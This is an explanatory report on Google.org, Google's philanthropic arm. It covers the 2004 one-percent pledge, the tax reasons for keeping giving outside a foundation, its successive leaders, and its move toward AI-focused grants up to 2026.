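# Google.org: leadership, structure and funding

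## How Google.org was founded, and why it sits inside the company (2004 to 2012)

Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, promised a philanthropic arm in 2004, shortly before the company first sold shares to the public. That arm, Google.org, is a unit of the company that makes grants, lends Google staff to outside projects and donates Google products. Google also set up a separate tax-exempt charity, the Google Foundation, and endowed it with $90 million in 2005, but the foundation was only ever one part of Google.org. In its first years, Google.org mainly funded work on clean energy, public health and poverty.

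### The one-percent pledge and the plan of 2005

The pledge comes near the end of Google's *Founders' IPO Letter*, which Page and Brin addressed to prospective shareholders while the company was setting up the Google Foundation. Page, writing for both men, said they intended to give the foundation significant resources, including employee time and "approximately 1% of Google's equity and profits in some form". He hoped the institution "may eclipse Google itself in terms of overall world impact".

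The founders worded this loosely. They stated an intention, gave an approximate figure and set no date, and "in some form" left open whether the 1% would be cash, shares, investments or something else. They did name the foundation as the recipient, and this was the first part Google changed.

On 11 October 2005, Sheryl Sandberg (2005), in *About Google.org*, introduced the name as an umbrella for the foundation, Google's own projects, and its dealings with charities and businesses. Sandberg was then Google's vice president for online sales and operations, and looked after the philanthropy until the company found someone to run it. Google would donate or invest 3 million shares, 1% of those outstanding after the public offering, over up to 20 years, and set aside 1% of each year's profits. The shares were then worth roughly $900 million, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Google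 Unveils Philanthropy Plan Valued at Nearly $1-Billion* (2005). Google began by giving the Google Foundation $90 million in cash and committing up to $175 million over three years to the rest of Google.org. Sandberg counted both sums towards the pledge, so they are not in addition to the $900 million. She also wrote that Google expected to give the foundation nothing more for the foreseeable future.

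The amounts were ordinary by corporate standards. According to a Mercury News report republished by NextBillion (2005), 1% of Google's 2004 profit was about $4 million, and $900 million over 20 years averaged $45 million a year, when many large companies already gave more than $100 million. The foundation's $90 million endowment was close to those of the Cisco ($102 million) and Intel ($84 million) foundations, and far smaller than the Gates Foundation's $27 billion. The experts in that report were struck by Google's plan to fund businesses as well as charities, and by its choice of world poverty and the environment, when most companies pick safer causes such as education.

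### What US law asks of a foundation, a donor-advised fund and a company

Google put about two thirds of this first money outside its own foundation. Tax law explains much of that.

A private foundation is a charity funded by one donor or a few. US law makes it tax-exempt but imposes duties, most of which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) enforces through penalty taxes. The IRS's *Private foundation excise taxes* lists five sets of penalties, for self-dealing, paying out too little, holding too much of a business, risky investments and improper spending. It also lists an ordinary tax on investment income.

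The foundation must spend a minimum amount on charitable purposes each year. This amount is based on the market value of the assets it does not use directly for its charitable work, minus any debt it took on to buy them. Five per cent of the result is the "minimum investment return" (IRS, *Minimum investment return*), which, with some adjustments, is the amount the foundation must spend. For an endowment of $90 million, the figure is about $4.5 million. A foundation that spends more can carry the excess forward for five years. One that spends less owes a tax of 30% of the shortfall for each year it remains, and a further 100% if it has not made up the difference within 90 days of a notice from the IRS (IRS, *Taxes on failure to distribute income*).

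Self-dealing means transactions between a foundation and its insiders, whom the law calls disqualified persons. These include substantial contributors, so a company that endows a foundation becomes an insider. The IRS list of forbidden acts includes sales, leases, loans and any transfer of the foundation's income or assets for an insider's "use or benefit". The IRS can waive the initial tax on other breaches if the foundation had reasonable cause and corrected the breach, but it cannot waive the initial tax on self-dealing.

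Lobbying is a taxable expenditure too, according to the IRS's *Private foundation taxable expenditures*. Grants to most organizations other than public charities are also taxable expenditures, unless the foundation takes on "expenditure responsibility", which means monitoring how the recipient uses the money. A foundation can therefore support a business for a charitable purpose, but with more work and more risk. It must also file a yearly public return and, unlike most charities, can't withhold its donors' names from the public.

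A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. Under the IRS definition, the charity has legal control of the money once the donor contributes it, but the donor keeps the privilege of recommending where it goes. The charity must be free to refuse the advice. Congress added the term to the tax code only in 2006, according to the Council on Foundations' *Legal Background on the Charitable Purpose of Donor-Advised Funds*. Such a fund does not count as a private foundation, so a donor can have considerable influence over it without taking on a foundation's duties.

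A company can also give directly, without a foundation. Most do, the Mercury News reported, largely to avoid a foundation's paperwork. The company pays from its own budget and deducts charitable gifts of up to 10% of its taxable income. For tax years starting after 2025, it can deduct only the part above 1%, according to The Tax Adviser's *Planning for new charitable contribution limits*, so a company that gives 1% of its taxable income can deduct nothing. Outside a foundation, it can also buy stakes in businesses, lobby and assign its own staff, with no minimum payout. But it lacks a foundation's reserve, which remains available for charity in years when profits fall.

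### One Laptop Per Child and the move out of the foundation

One of the first grants the Google Foundation wanted to make was to One Laptop Per Child, an organisation that aimed to get cheap computers to children in poor countries. Foundation officials hesitated because the organisation's mission was close enough to Google's business that someone might see the grant as help for the company, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Climate Change and Poverty Top Google’s Giving Priorities* (2008). Children with laptops become internet users, and Google earns its money from internet users. Under the self-dealing rule, the foundation had to avoid benefiting Google.

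Fuller, then Google.org's head of advocacy and communications, told the newspaper that this was "a flag early on". Executives began to ask what they gained from such a separate body, and concluded that Google should hold most of its philanthropic resources outside a foundation. She added that this was better for Google, "not for everyone".

Fuller was probably describing a decision made before she joined. *New team members for Google.org* (Brilliant, 2007) introduced her among the newer staff in April 2007, and the money had moved by October 2005. But Sandberg's post from October 2005 fits her account. It lists a $2 million donation to One Laptop Per Child separately from the foundation's grants, and it also closed the foundation to new money. Sandberg gave a broader reason at the time, telling The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Google wanted the flexibility "to take any approach that we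 think will have the highest return". Executives seem to have noticed the constraint when making the laptop grant, but the grant was probably not their only reason for escaping it.

Google.org soon used its new freedom, mostly for work that a foundation alone would have found hard to do. By January 2008 it had invested $10 million each in eSolar, which built solar power plants, and Makani Power, a wind-energy company, and it planned to put any returns back into its own work. Google engineers helped the Acumen Fund, a nonprofit that invests in businesses serving the poor, build systems to track its investments. In a project named RechargeIT, Google bought Toyota Prius cars, converted them to plug-in hybrids and let employees drive them to generate data on batteries and mileage. Google.org also put $2.75 million into two firms developing the technology, and the foundation paid for conferences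 and university research. Fuller expected Google.org to lobby more once it had settled its priorities.

The journalist Suzie Boss described the drawbacks of sitting inside the company in *Do No Evil*, published in Stanford Social Innovation Review and the fullest account of these years. Google.org went through the same internal budgeting as any other cost centre and did not have to publish what it spent, and a change in the company's priorities could undo its plans. In 2010 Google told her that it had no tally of its charitable giving for earlier years, so outsiders could not check the one-percent pledge. The 3 million shares also had no fixed schedule.

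Google.org was also no longer legally barred from helping Google's business. Instead it had a policy against doing so, which executives could end whenever they wanted. Fuller told Boss that the leadership did not want "sham philanthropy", and the staff avoided anything that resembled marketing. But Fuller reported to Google's communications chief as well as to the head of Google.org, so that the company could coordinate its public relations.

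### Larry Brilliant and the five initiatives

Google hired Larry Brilliant as Google.org's first executive director in early 2006. He was a physician and epidemiologist who had helped lead the World Health Organization's campaign against smallpox, and he later admitted he was at first sceptical about "going corporate". His job was to define the mission with Page and Brin. The themes followed the interests of its leaders. Brilliant cared most about public health, Sandberg about economic development, and Page and Brin about technical answers to climate change.

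Brilliant recruited specialists from government, foundations and charities and paired them with experienced Google managers. The staff grew from four to 25 in his first year and to 40 by January 2008. That month, after more than a year of research, he announced five initiatives meant to guide the work for five to ten years:

- bringing plug-in hybrid cars to market (RechargeIT);
- making renewable electricity cheaper than coal, under the name RE<C;
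- helping small and medium-sized businesses in developing countries, especially those needing between $25,000 and $1 million, to find capital and expertise;
- improving information about public services such as schools and clinics, beginning in India and East Africa;
- detecting epidemics, droughts and similar threats early.

Leaders from across Google reviewed the plan in the autumn of 2008, within its first year, and dropped the small-business initiative, apart from grants already promised. Sandberg, the initiative's main champion among the executives, had left for Facebook earlier that year. On 23 February 2009 Brilliant announced that he would hand over day-to-day management and become Google's "Chief Philanthropy Evangelist". By May he had left to work for Jeff Skoll, the former president of eBay.

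Brilliant explained in a post published by Google (2009) that the "greatest impact" had come from projects that used the company's strengths in technology and information. His leading example was Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of influenza from what people typed into the search engine. One former employee described to Boss "an inability to say yes, for fear of saying yes to the wrong thing"; others saw proposals fail because they were not ambitious or "Googley" enough. The three teams worked apart from the rest of the company, and engineers who wanted to help could not find a way to get involved. A nonprofit executive who had flown across the country to make a pitch felt as if she were giving a free seminar. Google.org also spent slowly. By 2010 it had made about $100 million in grants and investments, although the 2005 plan had allowed up to $175 million over three years for the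 work outside the foundation alone.

This shows that the first model suited Google badly, but not that the grants failed the people they were meant to help. The reviewers were Google executives, and they stepped in within a year of the launch of a plan that was supposed to run for at least five. Google.org had also aimed to use Google's talents before 2009. Brilliant said in 2008 that the team picked areas where it could draw on the company's engineers, as Delamothe (2008) reported in *Twenty first century native*. His criterion was right by Google's standards, but he then built a staff of outside experts who had few ways to act on it.

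### Megan Smith and Shona Brown

Megan Smith, an engineer by training and a long-serving Google vice president, took over as general manager in February 2009 and kept her job in business development. She shifted money and people from grants to products. Speaking of Google's almost 10,000 engineers, she told Boss, "If we give grants that don't leverage any of their talents, they can't play." She spread most of Google.org's staff, 80 people by 2010, across Google's departments, so that its engineers reported to engineering and its product managers to product management. Most of Brilliant's senior team left.

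New projects now had to pass a review much like the one for commercial products, but based on social benefit instead of revenue. Earth Engine, which used Google's computing power to measure deforestation from satellite images, was the first proposal to go through it. Reviewers asked its author, Rebecca Moore, why only Google could do it and how she would measure success. She showed a prototype at the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009. Within days of the Haiti earthquake in January 2010, Google engineers built Person Finder, a database for tracing missing people.

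Some observers, including the blogger Nathaniel Whittemore, welcomed the change. Whittemore argued that philanthropists had done well before when their giving reflected how they did business, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Debating Google.org's Revamp* (2009). Boss was more doubtful. Limiting projects to what "only Google" can do will rule out cheap, low-tech remedies that work, and Google.org had just lost most of the people who could have pointed them out. Smith had also suspended new investments in businesses, which had been a main reason for working outside the foundation. The foundation awarded only $1.3 million in 2009. By 2010, the main benefit Google.org still got from being inside the company was its engineers.

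Google.org changed heads again in April 2011, for reasons that had little to do with philanthropy. Page became chief executive that month and rearranged his senior managers in his first week. Shona Brown, who had run business operations and designed much of the management structure that Page was taking apart, replaced Smith as head of Google.org, as Search Engine Watch reported in *Was Google's Marissa Mayer Snubbed in Local + More Reorg Notes* (2011). Sellers (2012) described the move as a sidelining in *Another senior woman exits Google*, though Brown said she had begun "to feel the itch about social impact".

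Brown kept the emphasis on technology and chose three areas: wider internet access, cleaner energy and citizen engagement. Google.org's citizen engagement work produced Mexico's first live map of election results. Disease and poverty, which had been prominent under Brilliant, were no longer separate areas. Brown told her staff on 14 December 2012 that she was leaving, about twenty months after she took over. Matthew Stepka, a vice president from business operations, took over day-to-day management, and Brown wrote that Google's chief financial officer, Patrick Pichette, would have a "more engaged role", according to the Daily Herald's *Google head of philanthropy Brown leaves to advise startups*.

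## Jacquelline Fuller's presidency and the first AI grants (about 2013 to 2023)

Jacquelline Fuller ran Google.org for about ten years, longer than Brilliant, Smith and Brown combined. Under her, it returned to working mainly through grants, began lending Google engineers full-time to the organisations it funded, and in 2018 opened a worldwide competition for AI projects.

Fuller had written speeches for Louis Sullivan, the US health secretary, and had been deputy director of global health at the Gates Foundation, according to the World Economic Forum's *Jacquelline Fuller*. While at the foundation, she moved to Delhi to launch a $300 million health initiative. She told Cheney (2017), in *Q&A with the head of Google.org*, that the foundation had fewer than a dozen people when she started, and that nobody wanted to face Bill Gates with "fuzzy data". In 2007 she joined Google, where she first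 handled Google.org's advocacy and communications.

Sources differ on when Jacquelline Fuller took charge of Google.org, but 2013 is the best estimate. In mid-December 2012 Sellers reported that Stepka was taking over, and a week later *The Weekly Good* (2012), an interview series, still called Fuller Google's "Director of Giving". By 2014 she led Google.org as managing director, according to ImpactSpace's *Jacquelline Fuller*, a conference biography. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Ewing Marion Kauffman Foundation Taps New CEO* (2023) said she had led Google.org for ten years when she left. She was president by March 2017, and that year HuffPost introduced her as president of the Google Foundation too.

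Fuller's published biographies do not name the executive she reported to. Pichette, the chief financial officer, may have been her superior at first, but this is a guess based on Brown's announcement of a larger role for him.

### Grants, open calls and lent engineers

Fuller told Cheney that a company should start its philanthropy by working out "who you are and your unique skills, assets and resources". Google.org had once tried to build a separate engineering team, which she called "silly" in a company full of engineers. She preferred to work with teams across Google. Smith had reached the same conclusion in 2009, but Fuller was also happy to pay for other people's technology. In an interview with Chhabra, she compared this approach to venture capital, saying that Google.org looked for strong teams that could carry out their plans.

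Fuller's support for GiveDirectly, a charity that gives poor people cash without conditions, shows how loosely she applied the idea of fit. She was sceptical at first but changed her mind because randomised trials found less hunger, stress and domestic violence among recipients, and more new businesses. She also said mobile payments would let the charity grow. GiveDirectly's work didn't need Google engineers, and it would probably have failed the "only Google" test of Smith's time. Fuller also sat on the charity's board.

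In December 2012, Fuller's team launched the Global Impact Awards, a $23 million fund that took no unsolicited proposals. Her staff instead sorted through hundreds of ideas from Google employees. Google.org later opened part of its giving to applicants through the Impact Challenges, contests in which organisations propose projects on a theme or in a place, such as France or Colorado. Expert panels judge the proposals, and the winners usually get technical help as well as money. Inside Philanthropy's *Google.org*, a guide for grant seekers, warned that Google.org still chose all its other grantees internally, and that the themes of the challenges often lay outside its main areas of giving.

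The third part of the model was staff time. In 2018 five Google employees left their normal jobs for six months to work at Thorn, a grantee that builds technology against child sexual abuse. They helped build tools that find patterns in data so that police can identify victims faster. In January 2019 Google turned this pilot into the Google.org Fellowship, which let employees apply to work full-time for a grantee for up to six months. Google expected them to give 50,000 hours that year, or about 24 working years. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Google to Donate 50,000 Hours of Pro Bono Tech Help to Charities*, that was enough for only five to ten projects, all for existing grantees.

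### What Google.org paid for

Most of the causes had little to do with AI. Google.org gave Goodwill Industries, a job-training charity, $10 million in 2017. The first full Fellowship team, seven engineers and data scientists, later went there to find out which of the charity's training programmes worked best. Goodwill then ran digital-skills courses through 93 of its local organisations in 34 states, and about 200 Google employees helped teach them, according to Google's *With Goodwill, we're helping more Americans learn digital skills*.

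Google.org could also reach Google's users in a crisis. Fuller told Cheney that Google had shown an appeal for refugees to more than a billion people and promised to match their donations. The appeal raised $11 million in two and a half days for groups such as the International Rescue Committee, while Google employees set up Wi-Fi in refugee camps.

Google had funded work on racial justice for several years before 2020, and gave far more after the murder of George Floyd that year. Inside Philanthropy cited early estimates of more than $100 million for organisations in the movement for racial equity, including $1 million for the Center for Policing Equity. The Vera Institute received $4 million to build a data set on who is in American jails. Google set aside another $100 million for its response to COVID-19, which covered health, economic recovery and distance learning. *COVID-19 Response*,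 a list published by Google.org, includes smaller education grants such as $1 million to Khan Academy for online lessons and $2.8 million to INCO, which passed money on to local nonprofits in Europe and Asia.

Fuller told Cheney that Google had "risk-taking in our blood", but Inside Philanthropy called Google.org a bureaucratic funder that "doesn't take big risks". Both descriptions fit some of the grants. Giving away cash was unusual when GiveDirectly first came to Google.org, but much of the emergency money went to the Red Cross, UNICEF and others that any large company might have chosen. Of the roughly $100 million given in 2016, $50 million went to Google's home region, the San Francisco Bay Area, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *At Google, She Oversees $100 Million in Giving* (2017).

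### The AI Impact Challenge of 2018

In October 2018 Google gathered its charitable AI projects, such as flood forecasting and tracking whales by sound, into a programme called AI for Social Good. It also launched the Google AI Impact Challenge, an open call offering $25 million in Google.org grants to nonprofits, universities and social enterprises. Google told applicants in *AI for Social Good* that they did not need to be AI experts. Winners would also get coaching from Google's AI staff, credit and consulting from Google Cloud, and a place in a six-month training programme for start-ups.

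Google employees had quit that year over a Pentagon contract that involved drones, and the company had published a list of AI Principles in June. Detrick (2018) described the challenge as the latest in "a string of efforts" to clean up Google's image in AI. But Brigitte Hoyer Gosselink, Google.org's head of product impact, told Wallace (2018), in *Google Will Award $25 Million for A.I. for Social Good*, that Google.org had always looked for social uses of new technology and that the challenge was the "next page in that book". The Thorn pilot supports her account, since it had put people with AI skills to work for a grantee that same year. Given the challenge's timing and scale, though, concern for Google's reputation probably played a part too.

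By the deadline in January 2019, 2,602 organisations from 119 countries had applied. More than 200 technical and subject experts, from inside and outside Google, reviewed the proposals against five criteria, which Google.org's *Accelerating social good with artificial intelligence* (2019) sets out:

- potential for impact, with a clear route to real results;
- an appropriate use of AI, which had to make possible something that otherwise would not be;
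- feasibility, including access to data and expertise;
- scalability, or value as a model for others;
- responsibility, meaning consistency with Google's own AI Principles.

Google wrote the criteria, and an international panel of Google executives and outside experts then chose among the finalists. Fuller (2019), in *Google AI Impact Challenge*, wrote that she would be on the panel.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its head of AI, Jeff Dean, announced the 20 winners at the company's developer conference in May 2019. Each would receive roughly $500,000 to $2 million, according to VentureBeat's *Google awards $25 million in global AI impact grants* (2019). Fewer than 1% of applicants succeeded. Nine of the winners were American, although only a third of applications came from the United States. The Trevor Project planned to use AI to judge the suicide risk of young LGBTQ people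 who contacted it, and WattTime planned to measure power-plant emissions from satellite images. Hand Talk, a Brazilian organisation, was building a digital avatar that translates Portuguese into Brazilian Sign Language.

Google.org also published lessons from the applications. The first was that machine learning, in which software learns from examples, is "not always the right answer". Several applicants had wanted to use deep learning, a form of machine learning, to match disadvantaged people with legal information. Google.org thought a simple system of written rules would be faster, cheaper and easier for users to understand. It also found that many organisations wanted to use AI responsibly but did not know how.

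A later call, AI for the Global Goals, offered another $25 million for AI projects that served the United Nations' development goals. Kapoor reports in *Google's Philanthropic Arm Grants $3.3MN to Wadhwani AI* that the money went to 15 organisations. One of them had also won in 2019.

### One grant followed through: the cotton-pest app

Wadhwani AI, a nonprofit institute in India, applied to the 2018 challenge with a plan to help cotton farmers decide when to spray. Its main target was the pink bollworm, a moth whose larvae bore into cotton bolls. In Google's *How AI could tackle a problem shared by a billion people*, Wadhwani AI's representative Rajesh Jain explained that the team had worked on the problem for nine months and had software that could recognise two major pests. It needed help to make the system work for millions of farmers. Wadhwani AI received $2 million, the top of the expected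 range.

The work began with a week of workshops in San Francisco and a Google coach. According to AgroPages, a trade news site, nine Google.org Fellows later joined for six months and helped study how farmers used the app, redesign it and build faster infrastructure for training its models. Google also gives the number of Fellows as nine, though Wadhwani AI thanks two in its report on the 2021 season.

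The app, CottonAce, relies on traps that attract male moths. A farmer tips the catch onto a sheet of white paper and photographs it, and the software counts the bollworms. If the count passes a threshold, the app shows a yellow or red alert and recommends a pesticide and dose. Farmers with smartphones then pass the advice to neighbours.

According to Wadhwani AI, the University of Agricultural Sciences in Dharwad found a statistically significant rise in income among farmers who followed the advice in summer 2020. An outside agency surveyed users in four districts later that year. AgroPages, citing an independent assessment of that season, reported that profit margins rose by up to 26.5% and pesticide costs fell by up to 38%. These figures are best cases for farmers who followed the advice, and those farmers may have been more careful growers to begin with.

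A larger trial in 2021 was less encouraging. Wadhwani AI's *Pest Management in Cotton* compared 577 app users with 479 other farmers from the same villages, across five states. The farmers were not randomly assigned to the two groups. The p-value in the table is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the app made no difference, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

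| All states combined | App users | Other farmers | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton bolls damaged | 10.3% | 9.6% | 0.09 |
| Average sprays against pink bollworm | 0.91 | 1.05 | 0.14 |
| Yield (quintals of 100 kg per acre) | 5.06 | 4.78 | 0.19 |

None of the three differences was significant, and users had slightly more damage. In the state-level results, three of 14 comparisons were significant, all in the app's favour. Users had less damage and higher yields in Telangana, and sprayed fewer times in Gujarat. However, the Telangana yield figure comes from only 60 farmers, and with 14 comparisons there is a fair chance of one such result by luck.

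The trial may also have missed a real benefit, because some of the comparison farmers could have heard the app's advice from their neighbours, which would narrow the difference between the two groups. Wadhwani AI admitted that the pandemic had disrupted its checks and that it had filled in missing values with zeros. It had put more effort into getting farmers to use the app than into measuring the effects.

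Even so, few farmers used the app much. AgroPages had reported a goal of reaching 300,000 farmers in 2021. That season 6,284 farmers used the app at least once, and on average they opened it less than twice, although Wadhwani AI recommended taking a photograph every week. If each user passed the advice to ten others, as Wadhwani AI estimated, the advice would have reached about 69,000 people.

In 2023 Wadhwani AI won another $3.3 million under AI for the Global Goals, to extend the technology to India's staple food crops through the agriculture ministry's systems. Google's announcement included a statement from Wadhwani AI's chief executive that the app had raised farmers' profits by 20% and cut pesticide costs by 25%, but it didn't mention the 2021 trial. Fuller had told Cheney that philanthropy needed to be more open about what was and wasn't working, and Wadhwani AI was more open in this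 way than Google was.

### Whose strengths, and whose interests

The cotton project shows the appeal of Fuller's argument. A small nonprofit could hardly have hired nine experienced Google staff for half a year, and few other funders could have lent them. Google.org also asked grantees to open-source their funded work where they could do so responsibly.

But Google also sells the technology it is strong in. Yossi Matias, a Google vice president of engineering, told AI Business (2018) that the gist of the AI programme was "to encourage people to leverage our technology". Winners used free credit to learn to build on Google Cloud, and might well stay as paying customers. Google.org was not subject to the self-dealing rules that might have made this a problem for a private foundation.

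*Google.org* (2021), a Stanford business school case by Laura Arrillaga-Andreessen and Christy Johnson, examines how Google.org's team handles trade-offs between Google's business strategy and its social justice strategy, and how it measures value to the company and to society. One of the grants profiled supported the Equal Justice Initiative's memorial and museum on lynching in America. Commercial fit did not decide every grant under Fuller, since a memorial doesn't use machine learning or bring Google customers. But support for a cause like that depends on executives continuing to care about it, whereas AI projects also serve the company's interests.

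Choosing by fit also limits the solutions a funder will consider. The AI Impact Challenge could reject a proposal that didn't need AI, but it couldn't fund the cheaper rule-based system that Google.org itself thought would work better. By the end of Fuller's time, helping nonprofits use AI was a growing part of Google.org's work, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Google.org's Search for a New Leader Ends With Insider Pick* (2024). She left on 2 August 2023, after 16 years at Google, before the company had named a successor.

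## Maggie Johnson's Google.org: who decides, and how AI took over the portfolio (since 2024)

Google.org had no permanent head for six months after Fuller left, until Maggie Johnson took over on 5 February 2024. She had worked at Google for 18 years, most recently as vice president of education and university programmes, and had a background in teaching and research. She had been a professional musician in New York before she retrained in computer science and taught at Stanford, according to UN Global Compact's *Maggie Johnson*. In 2021 she was also Google's chief operating officer for research, according to Aspen Institute Central Europe's *Maggie Johnson* (2021).

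The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that Johnson brought two of her teams into Google.org: Education for Social Impact, and Research Solutions and University Relations. The education team fitted in easily because Google.org had paid for digital-skills courses for years. The university team made Google.org a regular funder of academic research.

### Academic research moves into the philanthropy

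According to Johnson's 2021 biography, the university work was meant to build research partnerships "to expand and enhance Google's R&D efforts". Her biography as head of Google.org contains the same phrase. Research funded for this purpose can still be good, but a private foundation that funded it could well have violated the self-dealing rules. Google.org is part of the company, so it could take over the work unchanged.

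The move also enlarged Google.org's record. In its *Impact Report 2025*, Google.org takes credit for more than $900 million in academic research funding across 16,000 awards and more than 1,700 universities and research institutions through the end of 2024. By then, the university team had been part of Google.org for less than a year, so Google almost certainly made most of those awards while the team was elsewhere in the company.

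Google.org has continued these programmes. Google announced that Google.org's 2025 academic research awards went to 56 projects led by 84 researchers in 12 countries. In November 2026, Google.org provided $13 million for 148 doctoral students (Yeh, 2026, *Meet the 2026 Google PhD Fellows*). It has also begun to fund organisations that serve many researchers at once, a change Google explained in *Beyond the Research Scholar program*. For example, Georgia Tech (2026) announced that Google.org had committed $5 million, with $2.25 million in the first year, to help scientists across the United States use AI.

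### Who decides

Johnson still appears to be in charge as of December 2026. She signed *Supporting new research on the impacts of AI* (2026) in April as vice president and global head, and in October she announced the year's science grants in *17 organizations using AI to accelerate scientific breakthroughs* (2026). Google has announced no successor since.

The *Impact Report 2025* names four directors. Three of them run the focus areas into which Google.org now divides its giving:

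- Shanika Hope: Knowledge, Skills and Learning, which covers education and job training;
- Leslie Yeh: Scientific Progress, which includes the university programmes;
- Rowan Barnett: Stronger Communities, which covers online safety, government technology and crisis response.

Amanda Timberg directs global programmes, such as employee volunteering, the Impact Challenges and the Fellowship. Google.org also has regional heads, including Liza Ateh for Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

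In December 2025 Google (2025) advertised for a head of grantmaking for the Americas, at a salary of $204,000 to $287,000. According to *Head of Americas Grantmaking*, the listing on data.org, the new head would set the philanthropic strategy for North and Latin America and lead the search for "AI-first interventions". They would also work with policy executives and country managers "to align social impact with business priorities". Under Fuller, Google.org's staff had talked about fit with Google's strengths, which is a different test from fit with its priorities. The job also involves due diligence and measuring results, so business priorities need not determine every grant.

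Less senior staff also have influence. Google advertised for a programme manager in AI for Social Good to manage grant approvals and portfolio strategy, and to write press releases with the marketing teams. Google does not state in any of these documents who gives the final approval for a large grant, or whether an executive outside Google.org can block one.

Four such executives introduce chapters of the *Impact Report 2025*. Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president and chief investment officer, introduces the chapter on skills, and James Manyika, who oversees research, introduces the one on science. Kent Walker, president of global affairs, introduces the chapter on communities, and Lorraine Twohill, the chief marketing officer, introduces the one on global programmes. This suggests that each executive sponsors an area, but not necessarily that any of them controls a budget, since companies often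 ask senior people to lend their names to a report.

In 2017 Walker's title was senior vice president for legal, policy, trust and safety, and Google.org, according to Stanford Law School's *Kent Walker* (2017), so Fuller probably reported to him then. Johnson's biographies do not name her manager. It could still be Walker, but Manyika is also plausible, because Johnson and her university team came from the research side of the company. Manyika also wrote Google's post on the funding it announced at India's AI summit in February 2026.

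Google's reorganisation of August 2026 does not seem to have changed this, since Johnson and Yeh were both still speaking for Google.org in October. Pichai and Hassabis (2026) presented the reorganisation in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* as changes to Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Demis Hassabis became the laboratory's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, Koray Kavukcuoglu took over as senior vice president, and Jeff Dean left to start an AI venture, according to Free Press Journal's *With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum*. The changes did affect a partner of Google.org, which ran its 2026 science challenge with Google DeepMind and Google Research (TWAS, *Google.org Impact Challenge*).

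### What outsiders can influence

Neither the *Impact Report 2025* nor the rules of the 2026 challenges mention an outside board that reviews Google.org's grants. Outsiders take part mainly as advisers on open calls. For the science challenge, Google.org staff and Google's own experts reviewed the finalists together with specialists from three partners (the Centre for Public Impact, Renaissance Philanthropy and Faculty). But Google told applicants in *Google.org Impact Challenge: AI for Science* that it would choose the winners and set the size of grants at its "sole discretion".

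Google called an earlier Impact Challenge for the San Francisco Bay Area a contest and wrote in the rules that a panel of judges would select the 35 organisations. In the *Application Terms* for its generative AI accelerator, Google told applicants that the call was "not a contest". Google may have changed the wording for legal reasons, and Google executives were among the judges on earlier panels, but the outside experts now have no formal power to choose the organisations.

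The University of California got Google to change its terms. Applicants to the 2026 challenges had to accept clauses on indemnification, warranties and the waiver of legal rights, which Google had indicated were not negotiable. UC Irvine told its researchers that no UC campus could apply. Google then revised the terms, and Warner, who runs the university's sponsored projects office, reopened the science challenge to researchers with a deadline of 1 May. The Berkeley and San Diego campuses were among the winners.

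### When AI took over

AI appears to have become dominant in Google.org's portfolio only in 2024, although the $25 million AI Impact Challenge dates from 2018. When Johnson's appointment was announced, Google.org had given more than $200 million to over 150 organisations for AI projects since 2017, about a tenth of the more than $2 billion it had given in total over the same years.

The total includes employee contributions, which went to causes that employees chose, so AI's share of Google.org's own grants was higher. Employees' donations and the company match make up nearly $2.5 billion of the almost $6 billion that Google.org reports for the period since 2004. If they made up a similar share after 2017, AI received about 17% of Google.org's own grants.

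In September 2024 Google.org put AI at the centre of its strategy and introduced the three focus areas. "Ten years ago, it was 1,000 flowers blooming, maybe 10,000," Johnson said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Two Decades In, Google.org Reimagines Its Role in the A.I. Era* (2024). She wanted to "align it with what's important for the company". Racial justice, to which Google had given heavily after 2020, is not one of the focus areas.

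The focus on AI extends to older grantees such as GiveDirectly, which Fuller had backed for its plain cash payments. Google.org's newer grant pays for cash transfers in Nigeria's Kogi State, where GiveDirectly enrolled 30,000 people in flood-prone areas and used Google's AI flood forecasts to pay the households most at risk before the water peaked.

Of the 20 posts that Google (2026) filed under Google.org between mid-November 2025 and early May 2026, 18 mention AI in the title or summary, though a few of these are general round-ups of Google's AI news. Publicity is a poor guide to spending, and the sums that Google.org has announced since 2023 are better evidence of where its money goes.

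| Purpose | Main programmes | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching people to use AI | AI Opportunity Fund | at least $120 million |
| Applying AI to other problems | Generative AI accelerators ($50 million); food and wildfire collaboratives ($47 million); AI for Science fund ($20 million); two Impact Challenges of 2026 ($66 million) | about $183 million |
| Studying AI's effects and risks | Responsible-AI research ($40 million); Digital Futures Fund ($35 million) | about $75 million |

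These programmes add up to roughly $380 million in about three years, against just over $200 million for AI projects in the seven years before. The comparison is rough because the table leaves out smaller grants and some of the money is promised for later years. AI's exact share of current spending cannot be worked out from the announcements, because Google.org does not publish a full list of its grants. AI has clearly dominated the new programmes since 2024, but employees still direct a large part of the total to causes they choose.

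### Training

The AI Opportunity Fund pays nonprofits to teach AI skills. Google.org says the fund is worth $75 million in the United States, with a target of one million people, and $120 million worldwide. The worldwide figure may include the American money. Much of the teaching uses Google's own material. Goodwill, for example, now offers Google's AI Essentials course in its digital-skills programme.

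Google.org reports that this Goodwill programme has helped more than 400,000 people find work or advance in their jobs. That figure is a poor measure of AI training, because Google was funding Goodwill's digital-skills courses years before the fund existed.

The training targets also cover very different kinds of help. A $10 million grant to the Manufacturing Institute is meant to train 40,000 workers, at $250 each. The Raspberry Pi Foundation received the same amount to reach two million young people, at $5 each. The ASEAN Foundation received $5 million and hopes to equip 5.5 million people with AI skills. That is less than a dollar each, so most of them can expect a short introduction at best.

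### AI applied to other problems

The largest group of programmes supports the use of AI as a tool. The two generative AI accelerators gave 41 nonprofits $50 million, along with coaching and cloud computing. The nonprofits themselves project that they will reach 45 million people by 2028.

Each collaborative brings several organisations together to work on one problem. Google.org committed over $27 million to the wildfire collaborative, including $13 million for FireSat, a planned group of satellites. Once all the satellites are in orbit, they should be able to spot a five-by-five-metre fire within 20 minutes.

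Science has been the fastest-growing part of the portfolio. Johnson announced a $20 million fund in *Google.org's $20 million fund for AI and science* (2024), and Google named the 12 recipients in *We're announcing the 12 recipients of our AI for Science fund* (January 2026). One recipient, the University of Liverpool, connects laboratory robots with human scientists and AI agents to search for materials that capture carbon.

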